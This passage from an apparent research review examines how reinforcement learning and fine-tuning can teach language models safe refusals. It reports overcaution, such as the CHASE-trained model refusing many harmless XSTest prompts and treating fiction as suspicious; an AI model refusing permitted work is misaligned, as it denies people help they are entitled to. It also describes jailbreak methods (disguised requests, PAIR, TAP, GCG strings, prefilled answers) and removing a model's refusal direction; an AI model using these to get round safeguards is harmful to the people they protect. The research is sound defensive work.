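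The hard task used Degree-10-Path-10 graphs, which have ten branches with ten nodes on each path. A model that followed branches accurately but chose one at random would succeed 10% of the time. The starting model never succeeded, so it must also have been making errors within branches. A full run of 1,000 iterations, with 32 prompts per batch and five responses per prompt, would have produced 160,000 responses. With no successes in that many responses, the true success rate was probably below about 0.002%.

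Prakash and Buvanesh tried four reinforcement learning methods on these graphs. All four stayed at zero:

| Method | How it should help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Compares each response with its group's average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | Every reward was zero, so there was no signal |
| VinePPO | Samples new endings from intermediate steps to find which steps improve the chance of success | No ending succeeded, so no step got credit |
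| Progress Rewards | Credits steps that help a second model, the prover, to succeed | Weak provers never succeeded, and with stronger ones the trained model began repeating characters |
| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | Rewards getting at least one correct response in a set, to encourage variety | Large negative updates produced repetitive text, and a stronger KL penalty prevented this without producing any successes |

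All four methods learned to solve the easier Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, where the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time. On the hard graphs, VinePPO and Progress Rewards trained for about five times as long as the other two.

Changing the training data worked. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal share of Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, which the starting model could sometimes solve, and trained with Dr. GRPO as before. The model then learned to solve the hard graphs too, reaching about 85% accuracy.

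Another of their models is even better evidence of transfer. They trained it only on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, for use as a prover, and it reached about 65% on the hard graphs. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require training on correct responses to hard graphs. The model trained on the mixture may have scored higher because transfer made correct responses to hard graphs likely enough to sample, so it could train on those too.

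### Which easier problems help

With each of two other sets of easy graphs, the model learned to solve the easy half of the mixture but kept failing on the hard graphs, and its average training reward levelled off at about 0.5.

Degree-2-Path-5 graphs have only two branches. The model learned to explore two branches and then give an answer, which works on those graphs but usually fails when there are ten. Degree-5-Path-2 graphs have five branches, but the destination is next to the centre. The model could find the answer by looking up one connection, so it never learned to follow a long branch, reach the wrong end and go back.

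Degree-5-Path-5 graphs are easier than the target, but solving them requires the same strategy. The model must follow a branch to its end and try another if the destination isn't there. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learns sequences of actions from the easier graphs as reusable skills. It can then search among a small number of skills instead of a vast number of token sequences, which makes it much more likely to find a correct path.

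It's often hard to know in advance which easy problems teach the right strategy, but Prakash and Buvanesh found that a trainer may not need to know. When they mixed all three easy sets with the hard graphs in equal shares, the model learned to solve all four sets.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer network. Each prompt lists the links of two chains and gives a starting node, and the network must find the end of that node's chain. Some examples are simple because they start near the end. With enough of these, reinforcement learning teaches the network to follow the chain one link at a time, which also works when the start is far from the end. If simple examples are too rare, the network's responses barely change, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the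 chain.

In safety training, direct requests for harmful help could correspond to the easier graphs. One model might refuse them because it recognises that a person would get hurt, and that strategy would also work on a disguised request. Another might have learned to refuse whenever the prompt contains a word such as "steal". Like the lookup on Degree-5-Path-2 graphs, this works on the easy cases but fails on a request that avoids the word. Both models would have the same refusal rate on direct requests, so we can't predict from that rate alone how far their refusals will transfer.

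Kissane's team found a refusal direction, which makes wide transfer more plausible. If many refusals depend on the same internal mechanism, training that strengthens it on some prompts should also affect responses to others.

### A safety experiment that began near zero

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. The training used about 800 direct harmful requests that the model already refused and about 800 disguised ones that it answered. A second model wrote the disguised requests by placing harmful ones in innocent-looking settings, such as fiction.

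They first trained the model with GRPO, sampling six responses per prompt. Complying earned a reward of zero, while refusing earned at least 0.55, and more if the refusal gave reasons or suggested something constructive. After this stage, the model refused 48% of the disguised requests, up from 0%.

The next stage was close to one round of RAFT with a safety threshold. The team sampled several responses to each disguised request at a temperature of 1.5 and kept the best refusal. When they found no refusal, they used one written by another model. They then fine-tuned on these refusals along with equal shares of refusals to direct requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones.

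The trained model was tested with five kinds of attack that hadn't been used in training. Its average StrongREJECT score, which runs from zero for a refusal to one for a fully convincing and specific harmful answer, fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The score fell by only 20% to 28% against an attack that revises the request after each refusal. For requests translated into less common languages, where the score was already low before training, it fell by 13% on one test set and rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on the other.

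The training also made the model less capable. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning marked out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in subjects that need reasoning, such as mathematics.

### What explains the rise to 48%

The rise may have come from refusals of direct requests spreading to disguised ones. Alternatively, the model may have occasionally refused a disguised request during training, and GRPO may have made those refusals more common.

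The 0% starting rate can't settle this, because the team included only disguised requests that the model had already answered. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 disguised requests 20% of the time. A trainer who samples one response to each and keeps the requests that the model answered will have about 800 left. The recorded refusal rate on those 800 is 0%, but the model would refuse about 20% of them if asked again. Some of the rise to 48% could therefore have appeared without any training. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't give a refusal rate from repeated sampling of the starting model, but they write that "most candidates comply" with the disguised requests, so some may have been refusals.

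Even very rare refusals could have given GRPO a training signal. With 800 prompts, six responses each and two passes through the data, the model produced about 9,600 responses to disguised requests. If it refused 1% of the time, about 96 of these would have been refusals, and at 0.1% about ten. At 0.01%, the chance of at least one refusal would still have been 62%. When only one response in a group of six is a refusal, it gets an advantage of +2.24, and each of the five harmful responses gets −0.45.

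Transfer from direct requests is a weaker explanation than it first seems. The model already refused those requests, so rewards within a group differed mostly because some refusals were better than others. Training shifted the model from curt refusals to more constructive ones without making refusal much more common. In Cheng and colleagues' formula, a strategy spreads to other prompts only if its probability changes on the training prompts, so refusal would have spread little. A real network could behave differently. For example, it might learn to open with a discussion of the risks, and it might then open the same way after a disguised request.

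The most likely explanation combines the two. The model probably refused a few disguised requests by chance, GRPO strengthened those refusals, and the model then refused other requests with similar disguises. That would support the claim that a model doesn't need safe responses to every unsafe prompt, but it would still need them for some prompts in the same family.

In the paper's only ablation, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated both stages of training with disguised requests from PAIR instead, an attack that revises its request after each refusal. The resulting model did much better against PAIR, with the score falling by 72% to 87%, but the average reduction across all five attacks was only 28.6%. Against TAP, another automated attack, the reduction was 9% to 13%, compared with 46% to 54% for the original version. As with the graphs, training on one family helped with another only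 to the extent that they had something in common.

This comparison doesn't distinguish between transfer and the reinforcement of rare refusals, because both versions trained on direct and disguised requests together. Training on direct requests alone and then testing on disguised ones would distinguish them, as Prakash and Buvanesh did with their Degree-5-Path-5 model. Counting how many groups contained a refusal in the first few training steps would also help.

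### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's range

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do anything that it couldn't already do with enough attempts. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large *k*, it has made existing successes more reliable without adding new ones, an effect known as sharpening.

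Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods only sharpen a model. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

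Lucky guesses could have inflated the starting models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For 24 of the 25 such problems the starting model had solved, it had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning.

Later in 2025, ProRL's developers reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a model for much longer than usual and used several techniques to keep its responses varied. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL extended what the model could solve on tasks where the starting model did poorly. Wu and colleagues' counts of gained and lost questions favour the sceptics, but they also found a few tasks, including the planning puzzle BoxNet, on which ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts they tried.

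Sun and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample. They invented a programming language and built puzzles in which the model uses it to write a program for sorting robots. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. They then rewarded partial success, measured by the share of test cases that a program passed. After the model began to solve a puzzle very occasionally, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The puzzles were all variations on one type, so a strategy discovered on one could transfer to the rest.

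Studies from 2026 have found movement in both directions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, side with the sceptics, although the small model they followed solved slightly more problems in 256 attempts after training. Cheng and colleagues found gains on some tests and losses on others, depending on the model and the training data:

| Study and test | Solved in one attempt | Solved in many attempts |
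|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, leg counting | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |
| Bangera and Gupta, GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (256 attempts) |
| Cheng and colleagues, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% (1,024 attempts) |
| Sun and colleagues, robot-sorting puzzles | 0% → nearly 100% | 0% → 100% (128 attempts) |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new capability. *KARL* (2026) argues that its search agent gained new capabilities because it does better in two attempts than its starting model does in sixteen. But even a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all sixteen attempts. Bangera and Gupta, by contrast, take success within 256 attempts as proof that the model already had the knowledge.

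The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains in a controlled setting only when pretraining had barely covered the task and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's range when it started from an unfinished pretraining checkpoint. When supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened what the model could already do.

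Changing the training method can also help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points, but it also used a few worked solutions from a teacher. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, added a bonus for responses whose internal representations differed from those of other responses in their group. On one mathematics test, the resulting model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model solved in 256.

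Such a bonus would give GRPO a signal even when all the responses to an unsafe prompt are harmful, because the bonus would vary between responses while the safety reward would not. It would favour a response that moved towards a refusal, but it would also favour an unusual way of helping the user steal.

The sceptical view is compatible with transfer between prompts. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had mostly trained on problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets, but they also did better on single attempts at tests such as Minerva, though the trainers had sampled no responses to those test problems. The dispute is about whether the starting model could already produce a solution, and RAFT doesn't need to make new responses possible. If training on burglary prompts raises the refusal rate on a shoplifting prompt from 0.01% to 99%, a sceptic can call that sharpening, but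 the model has still become safe on that prompt.

### From reasoning to refusal

A refusal is much easier to carry out than a mathematical solution. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the chance of success on a prompt is

$$R(x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{M}(x)} \pi(z \mid x)\, R(x, z)$$

where $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the set of strategies that can work and $R(x,z)$ is the chance of carrying out strategy $z$ correctly. In mathematics, a model may choose the right method and still make an error. A solution with 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time, succeeds only 37% of the time. For refusal, $R(x,z)$ is close to one, so the safe-response rate is roughly the probability of choosing to refuse.

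The token probabilities that Wang and colleagues measured are consistent with this. After ordinary instructions, their model almost never wrote "I can't fulfill that request.", almost entirely because it was unlikely to begin with "I can't". After those words, the rest of that exact sentence typically had a probability of about 11%, and many other endings would also have completed a refusal. Training on other prompts therefore only has to make the opening more likely.

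This suggests that refusal should transfer more easily than skill at mathematics. In the graph experiment, the model had to learn to follow a branch, recover from a wrong turn and keep track of which branches it had tried. A model that already refuses burglary requests can write a refusal to a shoplifting request without learning a new procedure.

Deciding when to refuse is the difficult part. A disguised request may share more features with a harmless story than with a direct request for harmful help. A mathematics model can try a new strategy on every problem and lose little where it doesn't apply, but a model that refuses every request is useless. Cheng and colleagues found unwanted transfer even in reasoning, where training on mathematics made some models worse at other tasks.

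The model from *CHASE* shows how this can go wrong. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests and 99% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. But it complied with only 44% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, and with 8% of those about harmless acts in settings such as games and fiction. Many disguised requests in training used similar settings, so the model seems to have learned to treat fiction itself as a warning sign. *CHASE* gives no XSTest score for the starting model, so the size of the change is unclear.

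The GRPO stage included no harmless prompts because the starting model already answered them well, so they would have produced little training signal. The later fine-tuning included ordinary requests, but these probably had little in common with the disguised harmful ones. Harmless stories and role-plays would have offset the refusal training better, because they would have taught the model to comply with prompts that closely resemble the ones it was learning to refuse.

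## The case for supplying the safe responses by other means

If a model never gives a safe response to some prompt, the trainer can take one from another source. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way whoever wrote the response, so the safe samples don't have to come from the model answering the plain prompt. *CHASE* used another model's refusals wherever sampling had found none.

Some models need safe responses from another source. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, sampled 50 responses to each of 10,813 prompts from three instruction-tuned models that had no explicit safety training. They scored the responses with a cost model, which works like a reward model but gives higher scores to more harmful text. For Alpaca-7B, 34.4% of the prompts had no acceptable response among the 50. The figure was 11.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B.

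The cost model can make mistakes, and a model that gives 50 unsafe responses to a prompt could still answer it safely up to about 6% of the time. Still, this is better evidence than an average refusal rate because it shows how many prompts selection would fail on. Even with K = 50, ranking would have trained Alpaca-7B on an unacceptable response to about a third of its prompts.

### Changing where the samples come from

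RAFT draws its K responses to a prompt from the current model. If the trainer draws them from another source instead, the chance of finding a safe one depends on that source's safe-response rate rather than the model's.

The RAFT paper suggests mixing in samples from other models, such as ChatGPT, or from people, to make the data more varied. In its GPT-Neo experiment, for example, samples from a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B raised the reward further than GPT-Neo's own samples did.

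The trainer may need outside responses only at the beginning. If they raise a model's safe-response rate from 0.01% to 1%, the idealised recursion with K = 8 takes three more rounds to reach 99%, using only the model's own samples.

### Starting from demonstrations

The most direct way to supply safe responses is to have people write them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built its Llama 2-Chat models by pretraining a model on public text, fine-tuning it on demonstrations, and only then refining it with rejection sampling and PPO. In one demonstration, a user asks for a brutal, abusive roast, and the response declines, explains that hurting someone's feelings isn't acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead. Meta had therefore already trained the model on responses of this kind before rejection sampling began.

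RAFT's main experiment also began after supervised fine-tuning, and Razin and colleagues found that a short round of this training could rescue reinforcement learning when rewards barely varied. But Dong and colleagues point out that new human-written examples are expensive, especially when experts have to write them, while a model can generate many samples by itself.

Demonstrations can help even when they have nothing to do with safety. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested a close relative of RAFT on three starting models, all based on LLaMA-7B. Their method samples a batch of responses, keeps the best and fine-tunes on it with a KL penalty. It raised the average reward when starting from raw LLaMA-7B, while PPO-based training did not. It did better when starting from a version fine-tuned on 12,379 ordinary instructions and answers, and worked with a wider range of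 penalties. From a third version, fine-tuned on 49,516 preferred responses, rewards rose only marginally.

So demonstrations made reward-based selection easier, but the raw model could improve without them. The instruction data probably helped by teaching the model to answer coherently. The experiment can't show how many safe responses each starting model gave, because the reward measured general quality and only some of the training prompts were attempts to get harmful answers.

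### Getting safe responses from the same model

A trainer can also get safe responses from the model itself by changing the prompt. In context distillation, the trainer puts an instruction to be safe before the user's request and samples a response. They then remove the instruction and fine-tune the model to give that response to the request alone. If this works, the model behaves as though the instruction were always there.

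The instruction can make safe responses much easier to sample. Suppose a model responds safely to a shoplifting request 0.01% of the time, but 60% of the time when told to avoid helping with crimes. The instruction then raises the chance of getting at least one safe response in eight samples from 0.08% to 99.9%. Vicuna's system prompt had a similarly large effect on Pythia 12B, but many of the resulting refusals were incompetent, so a raw base model may need some ordinary instruction tuning before its responses are worth imitating.

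*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used context distillation when its model produced too few good samples. The starting model was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 3,900 mostly harmless instructions and answers. In each round, a second model wrote new harmful prompts, the first model responded, and two reward models scored the responses for safety and helpfulness. Only responses that met the thresholds for both scores went into the training set.

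Few responses passed in the first round. The team therefore sampled more, with an added instruction to identify dangers, avoid answering directly and write something safe instead. They dropped the instruction in later rounds because it no longer brought much improvement and could make the model too cautious. In the last round, they sampled several responses per prompt at different temperatures to find enough training data. The table gives the share of responses that the safety reward model judged unsafe:

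| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own harmful prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |

The largest fall came in the round that used the instruction, but that round also had the most room for improvement. The same reward model also selected the training data, which could have inflated the results. Human judges found a smaller improvement on the team's own prompts, from 17.2% unsafe responses to 8.0%.

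Most of the starting model's responses in *MART* were already safe by either measure, so the paper is evidence about a shortage of good responses rather than safe ones. The helpfulness threshold made the shortage worse. In one example, the model refused to write a tweet accusing someone of taking hard drugs. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so the team discarded it. When a prompt asked about dodging taxes, they kept a response that listed legal ways to pay less. A trainer with similar standards needs a higher safe-response rate than the earlier calculations suggest, because some safe responses won't be helpful enough to use.

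Critique and revision turns harmful responses into safer ones. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, starts with a model trained to be helpful and collects its harmful answers. The model then criticises each answer according to a written principle and rewrites it, and training pairs the rewritten answer with the original request. In the shoplifting example, the model might first explain how to defeat a security tag. It would then point out that this helps someone steal, and might revise the answer to recommend a food bank. As Zhang and colleagues note, the written principles reduce the need for human labels, but the method still uses preference-based training afterwards.

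Having the model revise its own responses can work even when every response in a group is unsafe, because each one can serve as a first draft. But the model has to recognise what is wrong with the draft. In Miao and colleagues' tests, one model missed the risk in more than half of its own unsafe responses to disguised requests, so many harmful drafts might go uncorrected.

### Borrowing from another model

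If the model can't write a good safe response under any prompt, another model may be able to. Zhang and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned versions of three base models to analyse why each request was harmful and to respond accordingly. They then trained each base model on the safe responses from its instruction-tuned version, leaving out the instruction to analyse the harm. This combines context distillation with samples from another model.

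Because of its safety training, the teacher model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, still opened 93.9% of its responses with a stock refusal under the new instruction. To get more specific responses, the team made the teacher less safe by briefly fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples and removing its refusal direction. Stock openings then fell to 0.2%, and the average response grew from 36 words to 117. The team removed empty and malformed responses. They also checked a sample from each category of harm, since the weakened teacher might have written unsafe responses.

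Training on 1,000 of these responses, mixed with 9,000 ordinary examples, made Llama-3-8B safer. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a judge counted 224 refusals or deflections before training and 352 after. Training on fixed refusals instead raised the count to 315. Both versions refused just under 10% of the harmless but alarmingly worded prompts in XSTest.

Developers now routinely supply safe responses. *Beyond Safe Data* lists fine-tuning on curated safety examples among the main kinds of safety training, alongside reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and from safety-specific rewards. The published training data for Tülu 3, for example, includes two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. A model fine-tuned this way begins reinforcement learning with more than the refusals it picked up in pretraining.

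### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can add safety data even earlier, so that the base model itself gives more safe responses. *Beyond Safe Data* divided pretraining documents into passages of about 100 words, used a small safety classifier to judge each one, and inserted the result into the text as a short note. After an unsafe passage, it also added the end-of-document token so that the model would learn to stop there.

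They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Before any fine-tuning, they tested the models by giving them harmful text to complete. The notes cut the success rate of attacks from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% when the notes included a brief hint about how one passage led to the next.

The ordinary model already resisted about 90% of the attacks, so this experiment made harmful responses rarer in a model that mostly gave safe ones, rather than creating safe responses in a model that had none. Some of the new safe responses would also make poor examples for RAFT. When the researchers asked a fine-tuned version how to break into a car and supplied the first few characters of a harmful answer, the model added a nonsensical first step, labelled the text unsafe and stopped.

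The benefit didn't carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers tried safety notes in pretraining, in fine-tuning, in both and in neither, with ordinary safety examples in the fine-tuning data every time. They then attacked the models by writing the start of a harmful answer for them, or by adding a string of text found by an automated search (GCG). The table shows how often the models complied:

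| Where the safety notes appeared | Started answer | Added string, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Notes in the pretraining data helped only when the fine-tuning data included similar notes. A trainer who wants to use the safer base model's responses should therefore either sample them before ordinary fine-tuning or add such notes to the fine-tuning data.

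Adding safety notes to pretraining data can reduce the harmful answers a model still gives after harmful text is removed. The researchers tested this with small models in an invented medical world, where harmful requests ask which compound would cause a particular injury. Even models that had never read such an answer could work one out from descriptions of side effects. When the researchers supplied the first word or marker of an answer, a model trained on filtered text gave the harmful answer up to 30.6% of the time. Adding safety notes to the same filtered text cut this to 7.6%. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

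### Whether this refutes the necessity argument

A model can be trained to respond safely even if it does not already do so. Someone can write a refusal that the model would practically never produce, and supervised fine-tuning on that refusal will make the model more likely to produce it.

These methods don't refute the narrower claim that reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) needs some safe responses to select from, because they all work by supplying those responses. If RAFT begins after a round of demonstrations, its starting model has already learned from them to give some safe responses, which selection alone couldn't have taught it. RAFT then makes the model give safe responses more reliably.

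Context distillation and critique are weaker evidence against the argument than human demonstrations are, because they depend on safe responses that the model can already write under a different prompt. They would fail with a model that couldn't respond safely even when told to, or couldn't identify problems in its harmful answers. Human demonstrations and responses from another model don't have this limitation.

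A trainer can still use the narrow claim to identify the prompts that need outside help. In the test of Alpaca-7B, 7,093 prompts had at least one acceptable response in 50 samples, so RAFT could have used the model's own responses for those prompts. Zhang and colleagues discarded the other 3,720 prompts. They suggest that more samples, or verified responses from elsewhere, could cover these.

### The KL cost of an unfamiliar response

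A supplied response may be one that the starting model would almost never give, and a KL penalty can make such a response too expensive to learn. Suppose training raises the safe-response rate from $p$ to $q$ without changing the relative probabilities within the safe and unsafe groups. The divergence that RAFT uses is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

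As $p$ approaches zero, this grows without limit. Mukobi and colleagues use the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which penalises the new model for losing responses that the starting model gave. To raise the safe-response rate to 90%, the two divergences are:

| Safe-response rate at the start | RAFT's direction | SuperHF's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 8.0 | 2.3 |
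| One in ten billion | 20.4 | 2.3 |
| 0 | Infinite | 2.3 |

With a reward of 1 for a safe response, 0 for an unsafe one and β = 0.1, going from almost no safe responses to 90% raises the average reward by about 0.9. If the base model starts at one safe response in 10,000, the KL penalty in the direction RAFT uses is about 0.8, so the change is just worthwhile. If it starts at one in ten billion, the penalty is about 2.0, and the objective is higher if the model keeps giving unsafe responses.

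Whether a KL penalty keeps impossible responses impossible therefore depends on the direction of the penalty. SuperHF's adds only a limited penalty for new responses, although its sampling step still can't produce them. With RAFT's penalty, a trainer can avoid the problem by first fine-tuning on supplied responses and then measuring divergence from the resulting model, in which safe responses are no longer rare.

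### How long supplied refusals last

Developers and users often fine-tune a model again after it has been trained for safety, and this can undo the safety training even when the new data is harmless. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed refusals are especially vulnerable. They found that about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary requests, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses.

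They claim that behaviour learned in low-probability regions of a model's output is "easy to fit yet easy to overwrite". They accept that base models sometimes produce refusals they learned in pretraining, but they consider a stock refusal an unlikely continuation of a particular harmful request, with little connection to the request's content.

To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence that had nothing to do with the request. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They also measured the loss and the size of the gradient in the output layer, for four harmful requests and before any weight update:

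| Response to learn | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Fixed unrelated sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Response written for each prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 |

A loss of 6.74 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for a loss of 1.23. The fixed refusal therefore required a much larger change to the model, similar to that needed to learn an irrelevant sentence.

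"Low probability" here refers to the average token, while the safe-response rate refers to whole responses. A response can be more probable per token than another but less probable as a whole. At these losses, a ten-token fixed refusal would have a probability of around $10^{-29}$, and a 150-token response written for the prompt would have a probability of around $10^{-80}$. The longer response is still more natural for the model to write, because it is one of a vast number of similar responses. A response can therefore suit a model well even if no one would ever sample that exact text.

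The main experiment compared three kinds of safe response. Each model learned from 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 9,000 ordinary examples, followed by 10,000 more ordinary examples. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful response:

| Starting model and safe responses | After safety training | After further training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
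| Qwen2.5-7B, chat model's usual responses | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt-specific responses | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B, fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B, chat model's usual responses | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B, prompt-specific responses | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat model's usual responses | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 |
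| Llama-3-8B, prompt-specific responses | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

Training on prompt-specific responses produced the safest model at both stages in all three comparisons, but it didn't always slow the loss of safety. With Qwen, the share of harmful responses rose more than it did after training on fixed refusals, and with Mistral it rose nearly as much. Some of the final advantage therefore came from starting at a safer level. The rises are also hard to compare, because a model that starts with fewer harmful responses has more room to get worse.

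A test with further training on school math problems supports the claim about durability better. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the Llama model trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the model trained on prompt-specific responses.

These comparisons still change several things at once, since the prompt-specific responses are also longer and more varied. A more closely controlled test used only safe responses sampled from Alpaca-7B itself. Zhang and colleagues trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, and varied how they chose the preferred response:

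| Safe response chosen | Harmful after safety training | Harmful after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |

The responses to which the model gave the highest probability lasted best, although they weren't the safest at first. This supports the idea that probability matters, but the effect was modest compared with the overall loss of safety. In each setting of the supervised experiments, higher perplexity was correlated with a greater loss of safety (0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation was only 0.28 when the team pooled all the results. The team describes perplexity as a predictor of forgetting and doesn't claim that it is the cause.

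A trainer choosing among several supplied responses should therefore prefer one that addresses the request and reads like something the model might write. This won't make the training permanent. Even in the study's best supervised result, the model gave harmful responses to 58.7% of AdvBench requests after further training.

Developers may need to keep supplying safety examples whenever they fine-tune a model again. *Beyond Safe Data* mixed about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into later mathematics training and added a prompt marker that triggered the model's safety check. Harmful requests then succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 20.75% without these two measures.

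## What this limits when a model trains on its own outputs

Self-training means training a model on a selection of its own outputs. RAFT is self-training whenever all its samples come from the model being trained. The developer then doesn't have to buy or borrow safe responses, but the method relies on the ones the model already gives. If those are rare, RAFT needs a large number of samples, a judge that can pick the few safe responses out of many unsafe ones, and a training set that covers the prompts on which safe responses are rarest.

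### Judge errors when safe responses are rare

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are safe, and that a judge passes 95% of safe responses and 5% of unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge passes 95 of the 100 safe ones and 495 of the 9,900 unsafe ones, so only 16% of the resulting training set is safe. If 20% of the model's responses were safe, the same judge would produce a training set that was 83% safe.

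In general, if the judge passes a share $a$ of safe responses and a share $b$ of unsafe ones, the safe share of what it accepts is

$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

With $a$ fixed at 95%, this gives:

| Safe-response rate | Judge passes 5% of unsafe responses | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |

To keep the accepted data equally clean, the judge's error rate on unsafe responses has to fall roughly in proportion to the safe-response rate.

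Drawing more samples per prompt doesn't reduce the share of accepted responses that are harmful. At a safe-response rate of 1%, the 5% judge accepts at least one response for 39% of prompts with K = 8 and for 99.8% with K = 100, but 84% of the responses it accepts are harmful in both cases. Thresholding is meant to protect the model by dropping all-unsafe groups, and a large K weakens that protection. If a model never responds safely to some prompt, this judge has an 81% chance of accepting at least one harmful response among 32 samples.

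The effect of repeated rounds depends on whether the judge's errors are random or consistent. If they are random, each round multiplies the odds of a safe response by $a/b$, which is 19 here. If the model perfectly copied the responses that passed, its safe-response rate would rise from 1% to 16%, then 79%, then 99%, so self-training would overcome a mediocre judge. But if the judge makes the same mistakes every time, such as passing any shoplifting advice that opens with an apology, the first round leaves only safe responses and apologetic advice. The judge passes both in every later round, so the safe-response rate stays at 16%. A language model that judges with a fixed prompt probably makes mostly consistent errors, because it reacts to the same features of a response each time.

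### Selecting harder with an imperfect reward model

With a graded reward model, further selection can make things worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-K sampling with a reward model that is only an estimate of the true reward. (They write N for K, and their "base policy" is any starting model.) Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of the reward model on the starting model's responses, and $R_{\max}$ the range of the reward. Up to constant factors, the chosen response falls short of an ideal model's true reward by at most

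$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{K} + \sqrt{K\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ is a coverage coefficient: how many times more likely a response is under the ideal model than under the starting model, averaged over the ideal model's responses. If the ideal model gives only the starting model's safe responses, $C$ is $1/p$.

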